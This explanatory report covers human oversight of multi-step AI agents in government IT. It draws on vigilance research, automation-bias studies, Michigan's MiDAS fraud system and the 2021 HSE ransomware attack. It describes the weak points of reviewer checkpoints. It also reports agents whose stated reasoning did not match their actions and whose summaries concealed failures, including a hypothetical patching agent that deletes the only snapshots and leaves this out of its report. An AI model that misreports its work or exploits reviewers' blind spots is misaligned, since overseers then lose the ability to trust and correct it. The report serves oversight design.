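# Human oversight of multi-step AI agents in critical government IT

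## What a human checkpoint is and what it needs to work

Human oversight of an AI agent means that a person can approve, stop, correct or reverse what the system does as it works through a task. AI systems can now operate software as well as write text, and public bodies are starting to use them in the systems that pay benefits, hold records and defend networks. Governments now issue guidance on agents. A common safeguard is a person who approves the system's actions beforehand, or who watches and steps in. Psychologists and engineers studied for decades whether radar operators, pilots and process plant staff could do this kind of job, and much of what they found applies to AI agents.

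A multi-step agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a sequence of actions it chooses itself, using software tools. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the available tools, observes the outcome and repeats. A chatbot that answers a question and then stops has no such loop. A large language model does the planning. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, turns the model's output into commands and feeds the results back. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), the harness also orders the steps, validates outputs and manages failures, which makes it the natural place to build in a pause for human approval.

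Critical government IT means public-sector systems whose failure would interrupt essential services, expose sensitive records or wrongly affect people's rights or money. One example is a benefits agency's payment service.

### An agent that patches servers

Suppose such an agency has to install a security update on its payment servers before Friday's payment run. Someone opens a ticket, and an agent works through it roughly as follows:

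1. It reads the ticket and looks up which servers belong to the payment service.
2. It writes a plan: check each server, install the update, restart the services, test them.
3. It finds too little disk space on the database server and deletes old snapshots (saved copies of the server's state) to make room.
4. It installs the update, which converts the database to a new format.
5. It restarts the payment service and runs a short test, which passes.
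6. It closes the ticket with a summary.

Behind these six lines there may be dozens of commands, and an agent can issue them within minutes.

A human checkpoint is any point at which a person can approve, stop, correct or reverse what an agent does. A checkpoint could go in four places here. First, a person can approve the plan before work starts. That reviewer sees an outline of the whole job, but not the deletion of the snapshots, because the agent wrote the plan before it found that the disk was full. Second, a person can approve single actions, in which case the harness holds the command that deletes the snapshots until someone approves it. That reviewer sees the exact command but perhaps little of its context. Third, an administrator can watch the commands as they run and use a control to stop the agent. Fourth, someone can review the logs the next morning and roll the servers back to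 their earlier state, if a copy of that state still exists.

With a human in the loop, the agent waits and acts only if a person approves. Both kinds of approval in the patching job work this way. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without waiting while a person monitors it and can intervene, as the administrator at the stop control does. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency uses the same two terms and recommends prior approval for sensitive actions such as payments, entitlements and mass notifications. It classifies periodic audits and sampling after the action as "human out of the loop". However, a person who reviews the logs and can still roll the servers back counts as a checkpoint, because one purpose of a checkpoint is to reverse actions.

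Hardly anyone would want to approve every command, so rules or automatic checks usually select the ones that need a person's decision. Escalation means passing an action from the agent or an automatic check to a person. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer stops. It is easy to misread because it leaves out harmful actions the reviewer never sees. If the automatic check escalates half of all harmful actions and the reviewer stops 80 per cent of those, the catch rate is 80 per cent, but 60 per cent of all harmful actions still go through.

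A checkpoint works only if the person sees the problem, can judge it, and can act before the harm is done. Because all three are necessary, moderate weaknesses add up quickly. If each condition were met four times in five, independently of the others, the checkpoint would stop the harm only about half the time.

### Does the person see the problem?

During the Second World War, British aircrews over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for hours, looking for the blips of German submarines. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and Norman Mackworth investigated it in the laboratory. In his Clock Test, published in 1948, subjects watched a pointer move round a dial in single steps and had to report an occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National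 Academies chapter, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. Later experimenters found the same decline in many other tasks. It was typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15.

They also found that people detect fewer signals when signals are rare. People also do worse when events come faster, even if the share of events that are signals stays the same. A person watching an agent's command stream has both problems.

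Tiredness is only part of the explanation. Researchers distinguish between an observer's ability to tell signals from harmless events and the amount of evidence the observer wants before reporting a signal. In many of the experiments, this ability held up but observers became less willing to report signals, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were. Similarly, a reviewer who has just approved two hundred harmless commands may be awake and reading each line but no longer expect to reject one.

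Mackworth's 10 per cent decline should not be applied directly to server logs, because a double step on a dial is far simpler to look for than a bad command. Research on complex displays is also mixed. In one series of experiments with up to 36 sources to watch, the decline over several hours was small or absent, though observers still missed signals. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) concluded from Mackworth's work that it is "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely abnormalities, so an automatic alarm has to do it. A 10 per cent decline doesn't justify so strong a claim, but she rightly asked who notices when the alarm itself has stopped working. She also doubted that making operators keep a log would help, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

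For a person on the loop, noticing a problem late can be as bad as missing it. Detection delay is the time between a harmful action and when a responsible person learns of it. In the patching job, this delay might be seconds if someone is watching the deletion command, or days if the first sign of trouble is a failed payment run.

### Can they judge it?

Suppose the reviewer does stop at the deletion command. The reviewer sees it described on the screen as the removal of expired snapshots to free disk space. To judge whether that is harmless, the reviewer has to know or find out what else is on the disk, whether another backup exists, and what the update is about to do to the database.

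Bainbridge saw a basic difficulty in asking operators to check an automatic system that was installed because it does the job better than they do. If the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator cannot verify each decision in real time and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" where human judgement was not good enough for the job to begin with. Operators also learn how a plant behaves by running it, and that knowledge fades without use. She worried that the automated systems of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. A benefits agency whose administrators no longer patch servers themselves would have the same problem after some years.

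People also tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, which is called automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on it and found errors of omission, where people overlook a problem the machine did not flag, and errors of commission, where they follow wrong advice. Novices and experts both made these errors, alone and in teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented them. The review treats complacency, meaning too little checking of a system that usually works, as a closely related effect. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, which appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they normally do for anyone who approves an agent's actions alongside their own work.

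These findings predate language models, but recent experiments support them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent delivered code with a planted defect that passed the automatic checks, though the instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the solution met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An agency therefore learns little from asking its reviewers how confident they are.

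Self-rated beginners resolved about 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though the groups had only six and seven members. This is compatible with the 2010 review: expertise helps people recognise an error but does not make them look for it. A visible failure also helped, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had obviously failed, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The numbers are small and the participants were young volunteers in a laboratory, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how government administrators would perform.

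So far, there is only modest evidence that showing reviewers more of an agent's work improves their oversight. In the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read a step-by-step record of an agent's actions missed small errors with large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully affect their accuracy.

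### Can they act before the harm is done?

Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring lacks that picture and has to take over when something unusual is going wrong. If they must act at once, they act on minimal information. Bainbridge advised that a person can work out what is happening and shut the process down if it can be left alone for several minutes, but that failures which develop within seconds need an automatic response. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advised against building the process.

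Unlike a chemical plant, a software agent can wait. With a human in the loop, the deletion command does nothing until the reviewer decides, which can take an hour, but the servers remain unpatched while the ticket is in the queue. With a human on the loop, the detection delay, the time to decide and the time the stop control needs to take effect must together be shorter than the time until the harm is done. Stopping the agent can also do damage. If the administrator halts it after it has shut down the payment service but before it has restarted the service, claimants cannot use it. Bainbridge similarly distinguished processes that operators can simply shut down from those they have to keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight.

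How much a reviewer can fix afterwards depends on whether the action was reversible, meaning that someone can fully undo its effects at acceptable cost and in acceptable time. Restarting a service is usually reversible, but deleting the only snapshot is not. Restoring the servers may not be enough either. If a faulty update has already sent out wrong payments, a rollback corrects the database but doesn't recover the money. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter long agent runs, lists consequences that restoration doesn't undo as a separate problem.

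The person also needs the authority to act. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke the agent's access to tools, roll back staged actions and force a return to manual work. They point out that without these powers, people can approve but cannot meaningfully intervene.

### Why agents make all three harder

According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a conscientious overseer would have to follow the agent's written reasoning, its choice of tools, the exact inputs to them, its changes of plan and its outputs, all arriving faster than anyone can properly review them. Frequent requests for approval interrupt this stream. Because most of them concern something harmless, the overseer begins to scrutinise them less, a decline known as approval fatigue. Reid and colleagues call the wider condition "oversight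 saturation" and warn that it can set in long before any particular failure gets through. An agency may therefore have an overloaded checkpoint for months without knowing it.

A reviewer who sees one command at a time can miss dangers that come from the sequence of steps. For example, deleting old snapshots to free disk space is routine maintenance, and so is installing a vendor's update, even one that converts the database. A reviewer could reasonably approve each step on its own. Together they leave the agency with a converted database and no copy of the old one to restore if a fault appears later. To notice this, the reviewer has to remember the earlier commands. Errors can also carry through the sequence. If the agent misidentifies a server at the start, every later command may be correct in itself but aimed at the wrong machine.

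The agent's account of its work may not help the reviewer much. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' stated reasoning did not match what drove their actions, and their reports concealed failures. In the patching job, the summary "update installed, all tests passed" would be true but would leave out the snapshots.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that rests largely on other people's experiments, many of them on simpler systems. It addresses the objection that users will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a plan already under way. The distinction seems fair, but reviewers may still get better at the task with suitable tools and training.

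Many organisations have so far kept agents' sequences of steps short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, which found that 68 per cent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened and about 74 per cent relied mainly on human evaluation. How much checking an agent needs is hard to judge from its accuracy. The same work cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent.

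## Michigan's unemployment fraud system, with and without human review

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find and penalise fraud by unemployment benefit claimants. MiDAS decided most cases on its own and referred the rest to investigators. The state later reviewed both groups and published the share of fraud findings it reversed in each, which allows a rough comparison of automated decisions with partly human ones.

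MiDAS applied "logic trees", fixed rules that lead from a set of facts to an outcome. It could not choose its own steps, so it was not an AI agent, but like an agent it carried out a long sequence of actions in which each step relied on the one before.

### From a wage discrepancy to a seized tax refund

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five claimants, described the process in December 2020:

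1. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with what claimants had reported and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire. People with online accounts had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper had 14.
3. If no answer came in time, it concluded that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Some of the multiple-choice answers led to the same conclusion, even if the claimant indicated that the false information was unintentional.
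4. It issued a finding of fraud, usually at night, with notices that gave the claimant 30 days to appeal.
5. It demanded the overpaid benefits back, plus interest and a penalty that could reach four times the overpayment.
6. If the claimant didn't pay, it arranged for the tax authorities to hand over the person's tax refunds. If that was not enough, the agency garnished wages, meaning that it took money from the person's pay.

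Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS had no way to determine whether anyone had meant to deceive the agency, so the third step treated a failure to reply as an admission. The questionnaire didn't warn people of this, and many had little reason to check for a questionnaire at all. Patti Cahoo, the first named plaintiff, stopped drawing benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and a year later, because she had not replied, it found that she had committed fraud. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails and left its letters unread, since she was no longer seeking benefits. This was careless, but it was not evidence that she had lied in 2013.

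Errors also entered at the first step. Eligibility depends on what a person earned in a given week, but employers often reported wages by the quarter. When weekly figures were missing, the agency divided the quarter's wages evenly across the weeks, a practice known as income spreading. Someone who worked in January and was unemployed in February and March would then appear to have worked in all three months. The agency notified another plaintiff, Khadija Cole, that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014.

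Some of the data may have been missing. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a *Detroit Free Press* report carried by Government Technology, describes agency records that pointed to a major fault in importing data. As a result, the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

### The state's review

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency, the unemployment agency's parent body, published the final counts in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*. The review covered 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The reversal counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

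| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | about 44,100 | 70% |

News reports usually give the computer's error rate as 93 per cent, a figure from the first batch of the review. In January 2017, the Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had reviewed 22,427 of about 53,600 cases. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), 20,965 of these turned out not to be fraud. A published summary of the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court's ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) repeats the 93 per cent figure but credits the state's Auditor General with a review that the agency carried out.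 If the first batch falls entirely within the 40,195 computer-only cases, the reversal rate in the remainder was about 74 per cent. The final figure of 85 per cent is therefore the better one for the computer's decisions.

A claimant whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. According to the Talent Investment Agency, in most reversed cases the claimant had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Reviewers also reversed findings based on income spreading, because the US Department of Labor had disallowed it, unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages. Many employers were slow to do this, so some of these claimants may have committed fraud that the agency could no longer prove.

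Appeals provide separate evidence. The Michigan Office of the Auditor General published an audit of the system, *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)*, in February 2016. FOX 17 reported in *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) that judges upheld the agency in only 8 per cent of appeals over alleged misrepresentation. They reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest. This figure isn't the error rate for all findings, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal and sending a case back doesn't clear the claimant. But it is consistent with the review's conclusion that most of the fraud findings could not withstand scrutiny.

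### What the comparison cannot show

The error rate in the table is half as high for cases with human involvement, but that involvement may not explain the difference, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random. Investigators may have received the cases with more evidence, or those in which the claimant had replied and there was something to investigate. If so, the error rate for those cases would have been lower even if the investigators had done nothing.

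The review also looked only at fraud findings. If an investigator saw that a flag was mistaken and dropped the case, the review didn't count it. The published figures therefore don't show what share of mistaken flags investigators caught.

The possible range for the investigators' catch rate is very wide. Suppose 85 of every 100 cases referred to them were wrong, the same error rate as the computer's own decisions, and they correctly confirmed the other 15. For 44 per cent of their fraud findings to be wrong, they must have let through about 12 of the 85 errors and stopped 73, a catch rate of 86 per cent. If instead only 44 of every 100 referred cases were wrong, investigators who approved every case would produce the same 44 per cent, with a catch rate of zero.

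It is also unclear how much a person had to do for a case to count as partly human. In the five plaintiffs' files, "batch" marks each step MiDAS took by itself, and an employee's name marks each step a person took. An employee opened the three cases against Kristen Mendyk. The entries for issuing the findings and closing the cases read "batch" and followed one another within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness still gave the opinion that an examiner had made the decisions. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee typed in Pak's handwritten answers from two years earlier and opened the fraud cases, and MiDAS closed them about four hours later. If the review counted cases like these as partly human, its second group contained many decisions that no person had made.

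### What staff could see, judge and stop

In the computer-only cases, nobody reviewed the finding before it went out, so any error had to be caught afterwards. Claimants were best placed to catch it, but some didn't know about the finding in time. One of them, Michelle Davison, learned of hers only when the tax authorities intercepted her refund. Claimants who called the agency often couldn't get through. In a statement published by the Michigan House Democrats, a state legislator cited an audit in which about 90 per cent of calls to the agency's unemployment line went unanswered during a period in 2014. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

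The agency's managers had warnings too. A fund that collects penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million within four years, according to SBAM's *UIA to Refund $20.8M After Nearly 70% Fraud Cases Overturned*. MiDAS ran for less than half of that time, so it can account for only part of the growth, but the increase was large enough to deserve an explanation. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014, received updates on the project every week or two. She later testified that she had known of no issues with the system beyond an occasional "hiccup".

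With human review, an investigator at least had the case on screen, but that alone didn't help Davison. Her file shows employees' names beside all but one of the entries in the relevant period. The agency sent her a questionnaire at an old address in October 2014, and a later notice to the same address came back undeliverable. In December she called the agency and gave her new address. In January the agency issued another fraud finding without resending the questionnaire, although its own records contained the information that would have explained why she hadn't responded. She won her appeal in 2017.

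Even an investigator who noticed such a problem had little room to use their own judgment. Staff who decided cases worked from the same logic trees as the computer, and the trees required a finding of fraud when the claimant had not replied. The District Court concluded that the rules compelled the results in all five plaintiffs' cases, whoever applied them. Automation bias may also have played a part, but the shared rules are enough to explain why staff reached the same conclusions as the computer.

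CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, had advised the agency that MiDAS should only recommend decisions and that an examiner should review them. But under the same proposal, an examiner would need a manager's approval to depart from a recommendation, which made it harder to disagree than to agree. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered the penalty too harsh. In hindsight, this reluctance was a useful safeguard. With CSG's help, the state then drew up a specification for the new system that required software able to decide all types of issues "without staff intervention". It is not clear how much time investigators had for each referred case.

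Once a finding became final, the staff who handled it could do even less. The District Court described their roles in a 2021 opinion in the same case. The head of the unit that collected overpayments had no power to stop collection. Her staff told callers who disputed a finding to hang up and dial customer service, because agency policy did not allow transfers between toll-free numbers. Employees in the bankruptcy unit assembled files for the state's lawyers but had no procedure for checking whether the fraud finding was correct.

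A timely protest did not reliably stop the process either. Grant Bauserman, the lead plaintiff in another lawsuit, received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested in time through the agency's website. The agency took his tax refund in June 2015 and did not declare its findings void until that September. It returned his money, and after the review it set out to refund more than $20.8 million to others. But a refund years later does not make the original seizure reversible. By the end of 2016, three of the five plaintiffs in the *Cahoo* case had filed for bankruptcy, though the fraud debts may not have been the only reason.

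### The shutdown and the lawsuits

Moffett-Massey had the automatic fraud decisions switched off in August 2015, about 22 months after the launch, when employees told her that the system was finding fraud too often. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy group, testified that he had advised against the decision trees for fraud and that nobody had acted on his advice. It is unclear whether the advice reached Moffett-Massey or only her predecessor. In September, a US Department of Labor official wrote that an automated system was not allowed to make such decisions. Moffett-Massey replied that the agency's staff had found no such limit in the rules. The department formally found a violation in November. Michigan later banned by law fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

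Switching off the automated decisions did not undo the earlier ones. The fraud findings against Pak dated from December 2014, and the agency intercepted his federal tax refund in 2016. The state agreed to suspend collection and review the old findings as part of a settlement in a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced the settlement in February 2017 in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) and described it as codifying practices the agency had followed since the shutdown.

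Claimants sued the state for damages in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency*. In 2022, four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven judges held that people could seek money from the state for violations of their right to due process, meaning fair notice and a hearing before the state takes their property. The court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the agency had violated this right.

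The *Cahoo* plaintiffs failed to win permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals then ruled that Moffett-Massey and Geskey were immune from the remaining plaintiffs' claims. The agency had sent these plaintiffs notices and offered them appeals months or years before it took any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that this was insufficient. The judges did not decide whether the forms were constitutional. Claims against CSG and FAST Enterprises, the company that built the software, were still pending.

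### Did the investigators inherit the errors?

Someone who reviews the last step of a faulty process may pass on errors from earlier steps. The best evidence for this is the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report on cases with staff involvement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency had by then reviewed 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the original finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter. This one practice, which the agency had approved, therefore led to the reversal of about a third of all the findings reviewed. An investigator could follow it carefully and still accuse the wrong person. All other reasons for reversal together affected about 13 per cent of the cases reviewed.

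The reversal rate was much lower with human review, at 44 per cent compared with 85 per cent without it. Even a weak review might catch gross mistakes, which would matter a lot to people facing a penalty of four times the overpayment. The figures are compatible with this view but can't confirm it, because of the way cases reached the two groups. They do show that involving a person was far from sufficient, since investigators had handled nearly 10,000 of the findings that were later reversed.

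The later review is stronger evidence that people can correct a process like this one. Employees of the same agency reviewed the same cases and reversed 70 per cent of the findings. They no longer had to accept averaged wages, and they had to establish whether the claimant had been overpaid and whether the claimant had intended fraud. In 15 per cent of the reversals in the interim report, the agency managed to reach the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5 per cent, the decisive information had arrived after the original decision and was already on file.

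## Security alerts before the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service

In Michigan, the software was often wrong and staff corrected it too rarely. In Ireland, by contrast, the health service's antivirus software correctly detected an intruder six weeks before a major attack in 2021 and again in the final week, but the central IT staff who could have stopped the intruder did not recognise the danger in time.

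Early on 14 May 2021, criminals launched a ransomware attack on the Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides Ireland's public health services. Ransomware encrypts files so that attackers can demand money for the key. To contain the attack, the HSE switched off all its IT systems. Doctors and nurses lost access to patient records and laboratory systems, and many went back to pen and paper. According to the technology news site The Stack, 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy. The HSE refused to pay. The attackers released a key anyway on 20 May, but recovery took more than four months.

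The HSE's staff had much the same job as a person on the loop, although they were overseeing antivirus software rather than an AI agent. The main source on what they did is PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board and named after the ransomware. PwC worked from documents and interviews and did not independently verify all of them.

### From a phishing email to the ransomware

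On 16 March 2021, an HSE employee received an email with a malicious Excel file. The employee opened it on 18 March, infecting the workstation. Five days later, the attacker set up access that would survive a restart.

On 31 March, the workstation's antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike, which intruders use to control machines remotely, and Mimikatz, which extracts passwords. Ransomware groups commonly use both. The software was running in monitor mode, so it recorded the malicious commands without blocking them.

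The attacker then did little until 7 May, when they first broke into the HSE's servers and began using accounts with extensive administrator rights. The antivirus software on six servers, again running in monitor mode, detected Cobalt Strike. The attacker spread to seven hospitals between 8 and 12 May and launched the ransomware at about 1 a.m. on 14 May.

The table lists the main warnings. The last column is calculated from the dates and times in PwC's review and shows a range where PwC gives only a date.

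| Warning | Who received it | Response | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March: antivirus detects attack tools on the first workstation | Unknown | None | 43 to 44 days |
| 7 May: antivirus detects Cobalt Strike on six servers | Unknown; HSE staff noticed only after 12 May's email | None for five days | 6 to 7 days |
| 10 May, 5.06 p.m.: "Hospital C" asks about Cobalt Strike alerts | The hospital's security provider | Told the hospital that the risk was low | 80 hours |
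| 12 May: the HSE's security provider reports alerts on two servers | HSE Security Operations team | Ran antivirus scans | 25 to 49 hours |
| 12 May, shortly before midnight: "Hospital A" reports an intrusion that seems to come from the HSE | Office of the HSE's Chief Information Officer | Investigated, then blamed the hospital | 25 hours |
| 13 May: the provider reports unhandled threats on at least 16 systems | HSE Security Operations team | Asked for the servers to be restarted | 1 to 25 hours |

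Stopping the attacker would have taken more work after each missed warning. On 31 March, it might have meant dealing with a single workstation. By the time the ransomware was launched, the attacker had compromised 180 systems in eight organisations. The ransomware then encrypted files on more than 2,800 servers and 3,500 workstations.

### Why the warnings did not lead to action

It is unclear whether anyone could have seen the first two warnings when they occurred. The ransomware encrypted the server that collected the antivirus alerts, so the HSE could not establish afterwards which alerts had reached its central console. Even if the alert of 31 March did reach the console, the HSE had no effective monitoring to pick it up. It had no security operations centre (a team that watches for and investigates attacks), and nobody monitored the antivirus software around the clock.

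From 10 May, people did see the warnings but misjudged them. Hospital C found suspicious activity on a domain controller, a server that manages user accounts and access rights, and sensibly asked its provider for advice. The provider relied on what the antivirus software appeared to have done, and said that the threat had been dealt with and there was little to worry about. But the software had failed to quarantine the malicious files on two systems. The hospital did not investigate further, and the ransomware hit it four days later.

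The HSE's own provider sent emails with the subject line "Threat Not Handled" about a well-known attack tool on several servers. The Security Operations team replied on 12 May that it had run the requested scans. After the second email, it asked colleagues to restart the servers. Neither step was an investigation, and a restart is a weak remedy against an attacker who had already prepared for one on the first workstation.

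Hospital A also alerted the HSE, on 12 May. PwC does not name the hospital, but the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) identifies it as Beaumont Hospital in Dublin. The hospital asked about two network addresses, which the HSE traced to two of its own servers. HSE staff nevertheless concluded in an internal email at 12.47 p.m. on 13 May, about twelve hours before the attack, that the hospital was a threat to the HSE rather than the reverse. They did not connect the hospital's report with the provider's emails, although together these pointed to an intruder on the HSE's own servers.

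PwC attributes the weak response to a lack of expertise and of any established procedure for security incidents. The HSE had about 15 full-time equivalent staff in cyber security roles, two of them students, for more than 70,000 devices. Most had a background in general IT, and five worked in Security Operations. One interviewee told PwC that "security is not in my job description but I do it part time". The HSE had a contract for outside help in a critical incident, but staff had to recognise an emergency before they could use it, and nobody invoked it before the ransomware struck.

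Two other organisations recognised the threat. Hospital A called in specialists, reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts, changed its firewall settings and used security software it already had. It is not among the hospitals where investigators found encrypted files. The Department of Health received a warning from its provider on 13 May, at most 25 hours before the attack. It contacted the National Cyber Security Centre and hired a response company, which installed detection software on most of its systems. The software blocked the ransomware on the vast majority of them.

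PwC thinks the HSE would probably have avoided widespread encryption if it had responded in the same way. This is plausible for a response on 12 May but less certain for one in the last few hours. The HSE was far larger than either organisation, had no comparable tools and ran an open network on which an intruder could move easily. But the two successes show that a day could be enough for people who understood the warning and knew whom to call.

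### Alert load and false alarms

Security teams often have more alerts than they can investigate, which might seem to explain what happened at the HSE. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, a 2026 paper on how analysts sort alerts, cites earlier studies in which security tools produced many false alarms that took analysts considerable effort to check.

Because real attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Axelsson described this problem, known as the base-rate fallacy, about two decades ago. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, still lists it as a primary cause of alert fatigue.

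Suppose a detector examines a million events a day, of which ten belong to an attack. It catches all ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless events. Analysts receive about 1,010 alerts a day, and 99 per cent of them are false. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, five analysts working eight-hour shifts can check 240 and leave about 76 per cent without a decision, which the survey calls the uninvestigated rate. They could clear the queue by spending two minutes on each alert, but they would probably miss more attacks. Cutting false alarms to one in ten thousand harmless events would reduce the queue to about 110 alerts, which the same five analysts could check properly.

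These numbers are invented, but analysts do describe false alarms in similar terms. A 2022 study by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, cited in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026), is titled *99% false positives*. The study was a qualitative one of analysts' perspectives, so its title does not give a measured rate for security teams in general.

Frequent false alarms may also make analysts less willing to report a real attack, as rare signals did with observers in the vigilance experiments. One remedy, which *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) examines, is to have a language model sort the alerts first. This could raise the share of real attacks among the alerts analysts see. However, the analysts' catch rate would not account for real attacks that the model dismissed.

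Good evidence on how to help analysts judge alerts is still scarce. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* proposes a controlled study with 25 graduate-level students and 15 practitioners to test whether better-designed confidence signals improve their decisions, but so far reports only simulation results.

The number of alerts could at most explain why the HSE did not respond after 31 March and 7 May, though the lack of monitoring is enough to explain that. Alert volume can't explain the HSE's response on 12 and 13 May, because by then an outside company had picked out the important alerts and emailed them to the right team, and a hospital had independently reported an intrusion. Fewer false alarms would not have helped the team understand what Cobalt Strike on several servers meant.

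### The case for automatic containment

Software could respond by itself to alerts that people may not notice or understand. The simplest response would have been for the antivirus program to block what it detected. A stronger one is to isolate the machine by cutting its network connections, so that an intruder can't use it to reach other machines. Neither needs an AI agent, though an agent could choose between such measures or investigate after taking one.

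Isolating a healthy workstation inconveniences its user until a technician checks and reconnects it, which can be done in minutes or hours. Leaving an infected one connected may let an attacker encrypt the network and steal data that nobody can make secret again. It therefore makes sense to isolate a workstation before investigating the alert, even if such alerts are false fairly often.

Security software detected two well-known attack tools on the first infected workstation at the HSE, and the attacker did little for more than five weeks afterwards. Isolating the workstation at any time before 7 May would have closed the route that the attacker used. It might not have prevented the attack, because the group that infected this workstation had infected others at the HSE as early as November 2020. Investigators found no evidence that those earlier infections contributed to the attack, but the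 attacker might have used one of them after losing access to the first workstation.

Automatic containment also works at night. The HSE's national service desk heard of the first failures at 2.50 a.m. on 14 May, nearly two hours after the ransomware started. Technical staff held their first crisis call at 5.10 a.m. and decided to disconnect the network. That decision was quick for an organisation without a rehearsed plan, but it came too late to save thousands of machines.

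Defenders may also be getting less time to respond. *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, warns that attackers may use AI to work out within hours how to exploit a security flaw, and to target many victims at once. If an attacker moves from the first workstation to the servers in an afternoon, teams have no time to exchange emails.

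The HSE case is favourable to automation in one respect, because an automatic response works only against intruders that the software detects. According to PwC, the attacker was "noisy" and used familiar tools that modern monitoring software would almost certainly have identified.

### When isolation interrupts care

In a hospital, wrongly isolating a machine can harm patients. A workstation may be the only one on a ward where nurses can look up test results, and a server may hold scans that a surgeon needs that morning. If the hospital has to cancel an appointment or operation, the isolation is not fully reversible, because reconnecting the machine does not undo the cancellation.

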